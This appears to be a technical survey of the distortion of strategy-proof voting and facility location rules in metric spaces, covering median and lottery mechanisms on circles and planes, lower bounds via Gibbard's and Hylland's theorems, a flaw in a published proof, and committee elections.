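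The result is slightly weaker if only finitely many points on the circle can win. Dokow and colleagues found strategy-proof rules that treat voters equally when there are few such points, but showed that every strategy-proof rule is close to a dictatorship when there are many (as recounted in Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2025, *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle*).

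### Meir's rule for three voters

Lotteries avoid this growth. With three voters, random dictatorship has distortion 4/3, and Meir found a better lottery that picks each voter's location with probability proportional to the distance between the other two. If two voters are close together and the third is far away, the third voter's location is therefore unlikely to be chosen.

In the clock example, the rule picks 00:00 with probability 10/24, 11:00 with probability 3/24 and 21:00 with probability 11/24. The first voter's expected distance is (3 × 11 + 11 × 3)/24 = 2.75 hours. If she reports 02:00, it rises to 4.25 hours. If she reports 23:00, which is towards the nearer of the other two voters, it rises by only 2/24 of an hour. This lie shifts a probability of 1/24 from 11:00 to 21:00, which cuts her expected distance by 8/24 of an hour. But the rule still picks her reported time with probability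 10/24, and that time is now an hour from her true favourite, which adds 10/24 of an hour.

The rule is truthful in expectation for three voters in every metric space. Let x and z be voter 1's distances to voters 2 and 3, and let y be the distance between those two. If she is honest, her expected distance is 2xz/(x + y + z). Now suppose she reports a point ε away from her true location, which changes the reported distances to x + α and z + β. Her expected distance becomes

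$$\frac{y\varepsilon+(z+\beta)x+(x+\alpha)z}{x+y+z+\alpha+\beta}$$

Subtract the honest value and multiply by both denominators, which are positive. The result is

$$y\varepsilon(x+y+z)+\alpha z(y+z-x)+\beta x(x+y-z)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\big(y^2-(x-z)^2\big)\;\ge\;0$$

By the triangle inequality, α and β are both at least −ε and both brackets on the left are nonnegative, so the left side is smallest when α = β = −ε. The last step holds because her distances to the other two voters differ by at most the distance between them. Lying therefore never lowers her expected distance.

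On a circle, Meir also considers a version that uses the arcs between voters instead of distances. The two versions differ only when all three voters are in the same half of the circle, where the arc version gives the middle voter a higher probability. Both have distortion 5/4. Meir lowers this to 7/6 with a different rule that weights each voter by the square of the opposite arc. If that arc is shorter than a quarter of the circle, the rule treats it as a quarter. This minimum ensures that a voter who lies always runs a substantial risk of getting the false location she reported, and the rule would not be strategy-proof with a lower minimum.

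All three lotteries have their worst case when the voters are at 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00. The best time is 12:00, with a total distance of 12 hours, and 06:00 and 18:00 each have a total of 18.

| Rule | Probability of 12:00 | Expected total distance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 16 hours | 4/3 |
| Proportional | 1/2 | 15 hours | 5/4 |
| Squared arcs with a minimum | 2/3 | 14 hours | 7/6 |

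Meir also used a computer to find out how much better a lottery could be. On a circle with finitely many points, the conditions for strategy-proofness and for a given distortion are linear in the rule's probabilities, so the best rule can be found with a linear program. The solutions show that no strategy-proof lottery for three voters on a circle has distortion below 1.0456. For networks in general, the lower bound is 13/12, or about 1.083. So in some spaces, no strategy-proof lottery does as well as the median does on a tree, but these bounds are still far below the distortion of the best known rules.

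### Circles with more voters

The arc version of Meir's rule extends to any odd number n of voters. The arc opposite a voter runs between the two voters who are (n − 1)/2 places from her, one in each direction. The rule remains strategy-proof, but its distortion approaches 2 as n grows.

Farjoun (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* that PCD's distortion for five voters on a circle is 7 − 4√2, or about 1.343, compared with 1.6 for random dictatorship. In the worst case, one voter is at one end of a half-circle, two are at the other end, and the remaining two are about 59% of the way from the first voter to that pair.

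Rogowski and Dziubiński showed that tossing a fair coin between the arc rule and random dictatorship gives distortion of at most 7/4 for every odd number of voters. This improves on the bound of 2 − 2/n from nine voters upwards. The mixture helps because the two rules fail in different elections:

- If all voters but one share a location, random dictatorship has a ratio of nearly 2. The arc rule never picks the lone voter, because the arc opposite her has length zero, so its ratio is 1.
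- Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 voters, 0.25% of the circle apart, and one more voter directly opposite one of the groups. The arc rule picks the lone voter with probability 0.25%, which is enough to raise its ratio to about 1.98. Random dictatorship picks her with probability 1/20,001 and has a ratio of about 1.02.

The mixture's ratio is about 1.5 in both cases. Rogowski and Dziubiński's computations suggest that it is never higher, but nobody has proved this.

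### The plane

In a plane, the *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the voters' east–west positions and, separately, the median of their north–south positions. It is strategy-proof because a voter who misreports her position can only leave each coordinate of the chosen point unchanged or move it farther from her own, which never brings the point closer to her. Choosing the point that minimizes the total distance to the voters is not strategy-proof.

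The rule's distortion is at most √2, or about 1.414. The proof uses the *street distance* between two points, which is the east–west gap plus the north–south gap. This is at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times as long. The coordinate-wise median c minimises the total street distance to the voters, because each coordinate's median minimises the total gap in that coordinate. So the total straight-line distance for c is at most its total street distance, which is at most the total street distance for the best point o, which is at most √2·SC(o).

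Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, found the exact distortion for an odd number of voters:

$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1}$$

The distortion is 1.118 for three voters, 1.400 for 101, and exactly √2 for even numbers of voters. In the worst case for three voters, they are at (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The rule picks (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while (0, 1) has a total of 2√5, about 4.47.

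Goel and Hann-Caruthers also proved that no other deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats voters equally has lower distortion in the plane when n is odd. They could compare all such rules because earlier work had shown that every unanimous rule of this kind is a coordinate-wise median with phantom votes, for some choice of axes. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) extended the result to any number of dimensions and any electorate of three or more voters.

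Jia first shows that any rule that might beat the median can be replaced by one with no higher distortion that picks the value at a fixed rank in each coordinate, such as the third smallest. Reflecting an axis turns the third smallest into the third largest and leaves the distortion unchanged. In any election, the outcomes of the reflected rules are the corners of a box that contains the median. Total distance is a convex function, so the median's total is no higher than the worst corner's.

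Treating voters unequally can lower distortion when there are few of them. With four voters in three or more dimensions, counting one voter's report twice gives a distortion of √2, while every coordinate-wise median has a distortion of at least 1.488. Jia proved that this advantage disappears as the number of voters grows.

The street-distance argument gives a bound of √d in d dimensions, and many researchers had believed the true distortion grew at that rate. Gravin and Jia (2025) showed in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* that the distortion stays below 1.55 in any number of dimensions.

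### Turning the axes at random

The coordinate-wise median does badly when the voters are poorly aligned with its axes. Suppose half of a large electorate is at (1, 0), half is at (0, 1), and one more voter is at (0, 0). The rule picks (0, 0), with a ratio of almost √2, but the ratio would be close to 1 if the axes were rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the axes by a fixed angle doesn't improve the worst case, since the voters could be rotated by the same angle.

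Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, rotates the axes by a random angle before applying the rule. A segment of length 1 has a street length between 1 and √2, depending on the angle, and the average is 4/π. Replacing √2 with this average in the earlier argument gives a distortion of at most 4/π, or about 1.273, which Barak proved is exact. The rule is universally truthful because the ballots don't affect the angle. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, independently found the same value.

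In the plane, a lottery that picks only reported locations can't guarantee an average distance below 4/π times the optimum. If many voters are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the centre is 1 unit from each of them, while any voter's location is about 4/π from the others on average. A strategy-proof lottery that can also pick unreported points might beat 4/π.

The table shows the lowest distortion that strategy-proof rules are known to guarantee. The deterministic values are the best possible, as are the lottery values on lines and trees. The other lottery values are only upper bounds.

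| Space | Deterministic | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Line or tree | 1 | 1 |
| Circle, three voters | 2 | 1.167 (at least 1.046) |
| Circle, five voters | 4 | 1.343 |
| Circle, odd n of at least nine | n − 1 | 1.75 |
| Plane, any number of voters | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| Any number of dimensions | 1.547 | 1.547 |
| Any space | n − 1 | 2 − 2/n (at least 1.083 for three voters) |

Barak conjectures that in many dimensions the randomly turned median has distortion √2, which would lower the 1.547 for lotteries to 1.414.

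### When groups can coordinate

On a line, no group of voters can manipulate the median to the benefit of all its members. In the plane, a group can manipulate the coordinate-wise median. For the three voters at (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), the rule picks (0, 0). If the first and third both report (0.5, 0.5), that point wins, and the first voter's distance falls from 2 to 1.58 and the third's from 1 to 0.71. Random dictatorship has the same weakness in the plane as on a line.

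Tang, Yu and Zhao (2020) proved in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* that a unanimous deterministic rule must be a dictatorship if no group can lie so that every member gains. Its distortion is therefore n − 1. The result holds in all *strictly convex* spaces of two or more dimensions, where a detour off the straight line is always longer, as it is in the ordinary plane. The reason is easiest to see with two voters. If the winner is off the straight line between them, some point on the line is closer to both, and they can secure it by both reporting it.

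For lotteries, Tang and colleagues also assume that if all voters move the same distance in the same direction, the outcome moves with them. Every unanimous rule that groups cannot manipulate then has two fixed voters and always picks a point on the line segment between them. Such a rule has distortion of at least n/2 − 1. A rule that picks each of the two voters' locations with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2 achieves n/2. With 100 voters, preventing manipulation by groups therefore raises the best distortion of a lottery in the plane from at most 1.273 to at least 49.

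## Whether reporting a location helps a strategy-proof rule

Throughout this section, the candidates' positions are fixed and public, and only the voters' positions are private. On a line, the best distortion of a strategy-proof rule is the same whether voters report a favourite, a ranking or an exact location. Exact locations might still allow new strategy-proof rules, even if none of those rules has a lower worst-case distortion. In a plane, we have to ask separately whether locations allow new strategy-proof rules and whether they lower the best distortion.

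### Which rules each ballot allows

Reporting locations instead of rankings doesn't help a deterministic strategy-proof rule. Feldman and colleagues proved this for Euclidean spaces, meaning the line, the plane and higher-dimensional spaces with straight-line distance. Suppose a voter moves from one point to another without changing her ranking, and the winner changes from a to b. If she prefers b, she could have gained at the first point by reporting the second. If she prefers a, she could gain at the second point by reporting the first. So a strategy-proof rule must elect the same candidate at both points.

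A voter who is equally far from two candidates has more than one honest ranking, so ties need one more step. If she moves a tiny distance straight towards the winner, a strategy-proof rule must keep the same winner, because any change would let her gain by misreporting. If the new winner was closer to her than the old one before the move, she could have gained by reporting the new point. Otherwise, the old winner is strictly closer after the move, and she could gain by reporting her old point. A ranking rule can therefore copy the location rule by breaking each tie in the winner's favour.

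Rankings allow more deterministic strategy-proof rules than single-candidate ballots. Feldman and colleagues give an example with two voters and three candidates on a line. The left candidate wins if both voters prefer it to the right candidate; otherwise the right candidate wins. Nobody can gain by lying. The outcome can depend on which outer candidate a supporter of the middle one prefers, and a single-candidate ballot doesn't record that.

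With lotteries, a location can matter even when the ranking stays the same. Take a voter v who ranks x, y, z in that order, and measure how she feels about the middle candidate by

$$t=\frac{d(v,y)-d(v,x)}{d(v,z)-d(v,x)}$$

This number, t, is close to 0 if y is nearly as good for her as x, and close to 1 if y is nearly as bad as z. Her ranking and t together determine how she compares any two lotteries over the three candidates. Suppose she can choose either y for certain or an even lottery between x and z. On a scale where x is 0, z is 1 and lower is better, y is t and the lottery averages 1/2, so she chooses y if t is below 1/2 and the lottery if t is above 1/2.

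A rule that asks a voter for her location and picks the better of two lotteries for her is truthful in expectation. A rule that uses only rankings cannot do this, because voters with the same ranking can get different lotteries. The earlier example with candidates at 0, 6 and 8 works this way. Feldman and colleagues use a version with candidates at 0, 3 and 4. Their rule draws a voter at random. If she is at 1 or to the left of it, each candidate wins with probability 1/3. Otherwise the middle candidate wins with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/4 each. Voters at 0.75 and 1.25 both rank the candidates 0, 3, 4, but they get different lotteries.

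These rules jump from one lottery to another at a threshold. In *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014) prove that any strategy-proof voting rule that meets a mild continuity condition depends on rankings alone, even if voters can report how strong their preferences are. A strategy-proof rule that responds to preference strength must therefore violate that condition, as these rules do by jumping. They state the result for voting models with any restriction on which preferences voters may hold.

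Feldman and colleagues also argue that, with single-candidate ballots, truthfulness in expectation allows more rules than universal truthfulness. In their two-candidate example, the rule draws a voter at random, then elects her choice with probability 0.9 and the other candidate with probability 0.1. She may regret her honest vote once she knows how the random choices came out. But a universally truthful procedure gives each candidate the same chance of winning. It elects a randomly drawn voter's choice with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a fair coin between the candidates. The example therefore doesn't separate the two classes of rules.

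Locations don't help lotteries when there are only two candidates, just as they don't help on a line. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, illustrate this with a committee of teaching assistants deciding about a strike. Each member reports how many assistants in her department support the strike and how many oppose it, which in effect gives the department's location between the two options. If the committee adds up the counts, a member whose department opposes the strike by 60% to 40% does better by reporting that everybody opposes it. A strategy-proof rule can use only each department's size and which side its majority is on.

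The three-candidate examples are of little use for studying the worst case, because each rule in them has infinite distortion. The two-voter rule never elects the middle candidate, even if both voters stand there. The menu rule elects y or tosses a coin even if every voter stands at x.

### Lower bounds in more than one dimension

Feldman and colleagues gave lower bounds on the distortion of a lottery that is truthful in expectation when the space has two or more dimensions.

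| Ballot | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Single-candidate | 3 − 2/(d + 1) |
| Ranking | 7/3 |
| Location | 2 |

Random dictatorship gives an upper bound of 3 on distortion in every row. The bound for rules that ask voters for their locations needs only two candidates, because a strategy-proof rule can then use only each voter's favourite.

The construction for the single-candidate bound has d + 1 candidates at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle in the plane and a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each of d + 1 voters names a different candidate.

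1. Some candidate, say z, wins with probability at least 1/(d + 1).
2. The d voters who named other candidates may all be standing at the centre of the face opposite z. That point is equally far from those d candidates and farther from z. A voter there can honestly name any of the d, so her expected distance must be the same whichever she names. Since the d candidates are equally far from her, her expected distance depends only on z's chance of winning. So that chance doesn't change if she switches her vote to a, one of the d.
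3. Let all d voters switch to a, one at a time. Now d voters name a and one names z, and z still wins with probability at least 1/(d + 1).
4. The new ballots also fit d voters standing at a and one standing halfway between a and z. If a and z are 2 units apart, the total distance is 1 to a and 2d + 1 to z. The expected ratio is therefore at least

$$1+\frac{2d}{d+1}\;=\;3-\frac{2}{d+1}$$

The lower bound is 7/3 in the plane and 2.5 in three dimensions. It rises with the dimension only because the argument needs one corner for each voter. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries doesn't need this, and gives a lower bound of 3 − 2/n for n voters with ranking ballots in the plane. The same bound holds for single-candidate ballots, which can't do better than rankings. Random dictatorship has distortion of exactly 3 − 2/n, so a gap remains only for location ballots, where the best possible distortion is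 between 2 and 3 − 2/n. Feldman and colleagues listed closing the gaps for ranking and location ballots as future work.

### A proof for exact positions, and a gap in it

Five years earlier, Meir and colleagues had published a lower bound of 3 − 2/n for rules that receive much more information than a ranking, in their model of experts who label data points. If all the experts label one shared set of points, marking each point positive or negative, each possible set of labels is a corner of a *binary cube* with one dimension for each point, and the distance between two corners is the number of labels on which they differ. An expert who submits all her labels has reported her exact position. The classifiers that the rule can pick are the candidates.

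Meir and colleagues point out in the 2012 paper that the same model covers a building with central heating, where each tenant wants the heat on at certain hours and only some schedules are possible. A tenant's distance to a schedule is the number of hours at which it differs from her preferred one. Suppose the day has a morning, an afternoon and an evening of four hours each, and the heating can run during exactly one of them. This is a small version of the 2011 construction, in which the hours are the data points, with four of each of three types.

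| Tenant wants heat | Distance to morning | Distance to afternoon | Distance to evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All morning and 1 hour of the afternoon | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| All morning and 3 hours of the afternoon | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Both tenants rank the schedules morning, afternoon, evening. The tenant in the first row has t = 3/4, and the other has t = 1/4.

The 2011 proof begins with an argument that a strategy-proof rule can't depend on t and is therefore a ranking rule. The proof can apply Gibbard's theorem only after this step.

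The menu rule is a counterexample to the first stage. It offers one tenant a choice between the afternoon for certain and a coin toss between morning and evening. The first tenant in the table prefers the coin toss, which gives an expected distance of 5 instead of 7. The second prefers the afternoon, which gives a distance of 5 instead of 7. Neither has a reason to lie, and the outcome depends on t even though their rankings are the same.

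The error is in a sign. Let p(t) be the probability that the middle schedule wins when the tenant reports t. Strategy-proofness implies that p never rises as t rises, since a tenant with a higher t likes the middle schedule less. The proof takes three values t₁ < t₂ < t₃ and considers the sum

$$\big(p(t_2)-p(t_1)\big)\,t_2+\big(p(t_3)-p(t_2)\big)\,t_3$$

It then replaces t₂ and t₃ in the two products with the smaller t₁ and concludes that the sum gets smaller. But the differences in brackets are negative or zero, so the sum gets larger or stays the same, and the contradiction needed for the proof doesn't follow. Meir and colleagues repeat the step in the full version of the paper, and the 2012 paper cites the bound without a new proof.

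The 2011 paper's proof misquotes Gibbard's theorem as leaving only dictators and two-candidate rules. The theorem in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) also allows other rules that depend on a single voter. This error matters less because none of those rules is unanimous.

The menu rule is a counterexample to the first stage of the proof, but not to the bound. If every tenant wants heat all morning and at no other time, the morning schedule has distance zero, but the menu rule never picks it with certainty, so its ratio is infinite. The bound could still be true, but it needs a different proof.

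### Three candidates in a triangle

One can prove the bound for location ballots in the plane with a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 and never published. The theorem extends Gibbard's result to rules that collect numerical utilities. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) proves a version of it: when there are at least three candidates and every voter has a single favourite, the only strategy-proof lottery rules that satisfy a weak unanimity condition are random dictatorships. John Hegeman found that one step of the 2007 proof swapped two limits without justification, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) published a replacement.

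The following derivation doesn't come from a published paper, so every step needs checking. It starts with three candidates a, b and c at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, and any rule that is truthful in expectation, collects exact locations and has finite distortion.

**The rule is unanimous.** As with rankings, finite distortion means that c must win for certain if all voters are at c's location. If one voter moves to another point from which c is her only favourite, she can still get c for certain by reporting her old location. Every other lottery is worse for her, so strategy-proofness requires that c still win for certain when she reports her new location. Moving the remaining voters one at a time shows that c wins for certain whenever it is everyone's only favourite.

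Every possible preference over lotteries belongs to some point of the plane. The ranking and the number t together determine how a voter compares lotteries, so it is enough to find a point for every combination of the two. A small circle around the centre of the triangle passes through six zones, one for each ranking. In the zone where voters rank a, b, c, for example, t is 0 on the border where a and b are equally far away and 1 on the border where b and c are equally far away. It changes continuously in between, so it takes every value from 0 to 1.

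Voters at different points can have the same preference. For example, a voter at a and a voter farther from the centre in the same direction both like a best and are indifferent between b and c, so they compare all lotteries in the same way. A location rule might still respond to them differently, but Hylland's theorem covers only rules that depend on preferences alone. To apply the theorem, we can pick one point for each preference and allow voters to stand only at those points. The rule remains strategy-proof because this restriction only removes possible misreports. Each allowed location now corresponds to exactly one preference, so by Hylland's theorem the rule is a random dictatorship on those points.

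A voter at b and a voter just on a's side of the midpoint between a and b have different preferences, so the picked points can include both locations. The earlier bad election for random dictatorships, with the most likely dictator near the midpoint and everyone else at b, is therefore still possible. Its ratio gets as close as we like to 3 − 2/n, or to a higher value if the voters have unequal chances of being dictator.

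In Euclidean space of two or more dimensions, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee distortion below 3 − 2/n with n voters, even if they report their exact locations. Random dictatorship achieves this bound and needs only each voter's favorite candidate. It is also universally truthful, so requiring that stronger property does not change the best possible distortion.

The triangle doesn't have to be equilateral. Any three points that are not on one line have a point equally far from all three, where the six zones meet. The bad election uses the two candidates closest together, so no voter near their midpoint has the third as a favourite.

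Strategy-proofness restricts deterministic rules more severely. They gain nothing from locations beyond the rankings, and three candidates in a triangle allow all six rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships. The best distortion is therefore 2n − 1 in the plane too. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris needed to enlarge the space to prove this for any number of candidates, but three candidates in a plane are enough to prove the bound.

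The derivation doesn't fully repair the proof for the binary cube. With k data points of each type, the construction allows only k − 1 values of t strictly between 0 and 1 for each ranking, but the version of Hylland's theorem used here needs every value in that interval. The bound of 3 − 2/n for general metric spaces doesn't depend on that proof, because a plane is a metric space.

### Why a rule can't reward a willingness to compromise

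Hylland's theorem rules out some attractive rules, such as the following one for two voters and three candidates. If the voters share a favourite, the rule elects it. If not, it elects the third candidate when both voters prefer that candidate to a coin toss between their favourites, and otherwise tosses the coin. This uses intensity of preference sensibly, since the compromise wins only when each voter finds it closer in value to their own favourite than to the other's.

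Consider a triangle with corners a, b and c and sides of length 2. Voter 1 is at a. Voter 2 is almost halfway between a and c, slightly closer to c, so she is about 1 unit from both and 1.73 from b. If both voters are honest, their favourites are a and c, and the compromise is b. Neither prefers b to a coin toss between a and c, so the rule tosses the coin, and voter 1's expected distance is 1.

Now suppose voter 1 reports a location almost halfway between a and b, slightly closer to b. The favourites appear to be b and c, and a becomes the possible compromise. From her false location, a is 1 unit away, while a coin toss between b and c gives an expected distance of about 1.37. Both figures are the same for voter 2, so the rule elects a for certain, and voter 1's true distance from the winner falls to zero.

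The voter gained by presenting her favourite as a compromise. This lie would be harder to use on a line with b in the middle, because a voter on a's side of b who ranks b first and a second cannot be arbitrarily far from b. In a triangle, each candidate can be the compromise between the other two.

### Voters who count for different amounts

The theorem determines the form of the rule but not each voter's probability of being the dictator. These probabilities matter when voters have unequal weights, as when delegates represent districts of different sizes. Let voter i have weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let social cost be the weighted average distance. Meir and colleagues found the best probabilities for this case.

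Suppose the rule draws voter i with probability pᵢ. As with a single dictator, electing her favourite instead of the best candidate o adds at most 2d(i, o) to every other voter's distance, so the average rises by at most 2(1 − wᵢ)d(i, o). The expected increase is therefore at most

$$\sum_i 2p_i(1-w_i)\,d(i,o)$$

whereas the social cost of o is the sum of wᵢd(i, o). The distortion is at most 1 plus the largest value of 2pᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/wᵢ. Placing the voter with the largest value near a midpoint and everyone else at the other candidate shows that this bound is exact. The bound is lowest when the value is the same for all voters, which happens when pᵢ is proportional to wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ).

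Here is a comparison for three voters with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

| Rule | Probabilities | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest voter decides | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Draw voters by weight | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Draw by w/(1 − w) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.2 |

With three equally weighted voters, the best distortion is 7/3. Meir and colleagues prove that their rule never has distortion above 3 − 2/n, so equal weights are the hardest case. By the triangle argument, no rule that collects locations can improve on these probabilities in the plane, whatever the weights.

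The earlier lottery uses the same formula with weights based on candidates' shares of first places, so voters can manipulate it by casting false votes that change those shares. Here the weights are fixed before anyone votes, so no report can change them.

### Four candidates can be easier than three

The lower bound of 3 − 2/n holds for the worst arrangement of candidates, but a town usually knows where its candidates are. On a line, the spike rule does better than this bound. Some arrangements in the plane, such as a rectangle, also allow strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorship. The argument for the rectangle is again a derivation, not a published result.

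Suppose four candidates stand at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. They might be platforms that combine positions on two yes-or-no issues. A voter whose favourite is the bottom left corner always ranks the top right corner last. Many preferences therefore can't occur, so Hylland's theorem doesn't apply.

Each voter names her favourite corner. The spike mechanism decides between left and right, and runs again with a separate draw to decide between bottom and top. A voter's squared distance to a corner is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical gaps. So a voter on the left is closer to the left corner than to the right corner at the same height, whichever height wins, and likewise for bottom and top. She has no reason to misreport either side, so the rule is universally truthful.

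Let the best candidate, o, be the bottom left corner. Let q be the share of voters who name a corner on the right and r the share who name a corner at the top. If right wins instead of left, voters on the right lose nothing and the others lose at most 2 each, so the average loss is at most 2(1 − q). Spike elects right with probability at most q/(2(1 − q)), so the expected average loss is at most q. The same argument gives an expected loss of at most r for the vertical choice. If both choices are wrong, the losses add up, because the move from o to the opposite corner can be split into two steps along the sides.

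A voter who is on the right or at the top, but not both, is at least 1 unit from o and counts once in q + r. A voter who is both is at least √2 from o and counts twice. So q + r is at most √2 times the average distance to o, and the distortion is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for any number of voters.

Random dictatorship's distortion is 2.5 with four voters and approaches 3 as their number grows. The difference is larger without lotteries. If a majority decides each side, the expected losses in the argument become at most 2q and 2r, which gives a bound of 1 + 2√2, about 3.83. Removing one corner of the square leaves three candidates in a triangle, and the best distortion rises to 3 − 2/n for lotteries and 2n − 1 for deterministic rules.

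Both rules for the square use only voters' favourites. It seems to be unknown whether a rule that collects exact locations could achieve a distortion below 2.41 on a square, and the same is true of most other arrangements with four or more candidates. One example is a triangle with a fourth candidate inside it. No voter is farther from that candidate than from the farthest corner, so it is never anyone's last choice and the triangle argument fails, but this doesn't give us a better rule.

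The answer is also unknown if every voter has the same position as some candidate, as when a group elects one of its own members. A location ballot then contains only a candidate's name. Random dictatorship has distortion of at most 2 − 2/n in this case. Meir and colleagues left open in 2012 whether a more sophisticated lottery could do better, and thought it natural to conjecture that none could.

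### Small gains and typical elections

The triangle argument needs strict strategy-proofness, under which no voter gains anything by lying. Locations become useful as soon as small gains are allowed. Consider a rule that runs random dictatorship with probability 0.9 and otherwise elects the candidate with the smallest total distance to the reported locations. A voter can gain from lying only in the second part, so the expected gain is at most a tenth of the largest distance between two candidates. If voters stay truthful despite this possible gain, the second part uses their locations to elect the best candidate and has distortion 1. The rule's distortion is then at most 0.9 × (3 − 2/n) + 0.1 × 1, which is below 2.8. If the second part runs with probability δ, the bound for large electorates is 3 − 2δ.

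A similar construction with rankings replaces the second part with the best lottery known for honest voters, which has distortion 2.1248, but its bound falls only to about 3 − 0.88δ. This suggests that location ballots may do better than rankings under such a condition, but doesn't prove it, since better ranking rules may exist. The bound fails if a voter decides to misreport for a small gain.

Another option is to judge a rule by its average performance. The argument for unanimity starts from an election in which all voters are located at one candidate. A town that never expects such an election can accept a rule that fails in it. Suppose past votes suggest that c will not be the best of three sites. A majority vote between a and b is strategy-proof and has a ratio of at most 3 whenever c isn't the best, and it never builds at c, as random dictatorship sometimes would. Menus that depend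 on intensity also become possible again. How much they could lower the average cost depends on where voters tend to be located, which worst-case theorems don't cover.

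## Choosing a committee

Let k be the number of seats to fill, and suppose that honest voters rank all the candidates. When k is 1, some rule that uses only these rankings always stays within a factor of 3 of the best choice. For larger committees, the guarantee depends on how we define a voter's distance to a committee. If only her nearest member counts, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee any finite factor when k is 3 or more.

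### Three ways to measure a committee's cost

A voter's distance to a committee can be measured as the sum of the distances to all its members. This suits a panel whose members have equal influence, such as reviewers whose combined ratings decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Counting only the distance to the nearest member suits parks or fire stations. Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris (2022), in *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting*, use the distance to the q-th nearest member, which is the nearest when q = 1 and the farthest when q equals the committee size k. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) note in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* that most work on committees uses the sum or this q-th distance.

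The best committee can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose 60 voters and five candidates are at 0, 40 voters and five candidates are at 10, and the committee has five seats. The table gives the total cost over all voters.

| Members at 0 and at 10 | Sum over members | Nearest member | Third-nearest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 and 2 | 2,400 | 0 | 400 |
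| 1 and 4 | 2,800 | 0 | 600 |

When voters form two camps and each voter's cost is the sum of their distances to the committee members, the best committee gives the majority every seat. Caragiannis and colleagues call this the tyranny of the majority and give it as a reason to prefer the distance to the q-th nearest member. Using the distance to the nearest member gives both camps a seat, but it doesn't distinguish a proportional committee from one where the minority holds four of the five seats.

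### Adding up the distances

*Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy, 2018) shows that if a committee's cost is the sum of its members' social costs, filling the seats one at a time with a single-winner rule of distortion δ gives a committee with distortion at most δ. Let o₁, …, oₖ be the best committee, ordered from lowest to highest social cost. When the rule fills seat i, only i − 1 candidates are gone, so at least one of o₁, …, oᵢ is still available. The new member's social cost is therefore at most δ·SC(oᵢ), and summing over the seats gives at most δ times the best total. With Plurality Veto, the bound is 3.

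On a line, a rule can do better by electing members from both sides. A voter's average distance to the members equals her expected distance to one member drawn at random, so a mixed committee protects against bad cases as a coin toss does. Suppose three candidates are at 0 and three at 2, and half the voters prefer each side. If three members are elected, one side must get at least two seats. Suppose that side's supporters are at 1 and all other voters are at the other side's candidates. The average distance from the voters is then 3/2 for each member from the majority side and 1/2 for each member from the other. These averages sum to at least 3.5 for the elected committee and 1.5 for the best one, a ratio of at least 7/3.

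Splitting an even number of seats equally isn't always good. Suppose there are two seats, two candidates at 0 and two at 2, and 58.6% of the voters rank the candidates at 0 first. If this majority is at 0 and the rest are at 1, electing one candidate from each end makes the total distance from voters to committee members 2.41 times the minimum. Electing both candidates at 0 gives the same ratio if the majority is at 1 and the rest are at 2.

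*Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (Babashah, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) presents the *Polar Comparison Rule*, which matches both limits, 1 + √2 for two seats and 7/3 for three.

1. Elect the median voter's favourite.
2. On each side of the median voter, find the nearest candidate who doesn't yet have a seat.
3. Compare these two by the number of voters who prefer each, with a bias towards the side opposite the first winner.

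The rule doesn't need the positions of voters or candidates, because we can work out the order of the candidates on the line from the rankings, up to reversal, after removing every candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate. We can also find the median voter's ranking. For larger committees, we can repeat the rules for two and three seats, with a distortion guarantee between 7/3 and 2.41. The lower bound on distortion falls towards 2 as the number of seats grows, provided that fewer than half of the candidates get seats.

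If the aim is instead to minimize the largest total distance any voter has to the committee, any committee whose members all lie between the leftmost and rightmost voters has a ratio of at most 2. If those two voters are D apart, no voter's total distance to such a committee of k members exceeds kD. For any committee of k members, the totals of the two outermost voters add up to at least kD, so one of them is at least kD/2.

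### When only some members count

Caragiannis and colleagues found that the best distortion under the q-th distance depends on how q compares with k.

| Which member counts | Best distortion from rankings | With five seats |
|---|---|---|
| q ≤ k/3 | unbounded | q = 1 |
| k/3 < q ≤ k/2 | proportional to the number of voters n | q = 2 |
| q > k/2 | 3 | q = 3, 4 or 5 |

Lotteries don't help in the first two rows. The smallest bad case for nearest-member cost has three seats, four candidates and four voters.

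| Voter | Ranking | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | c, d, b, a | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | d, c, b, a | 4 | 0 |

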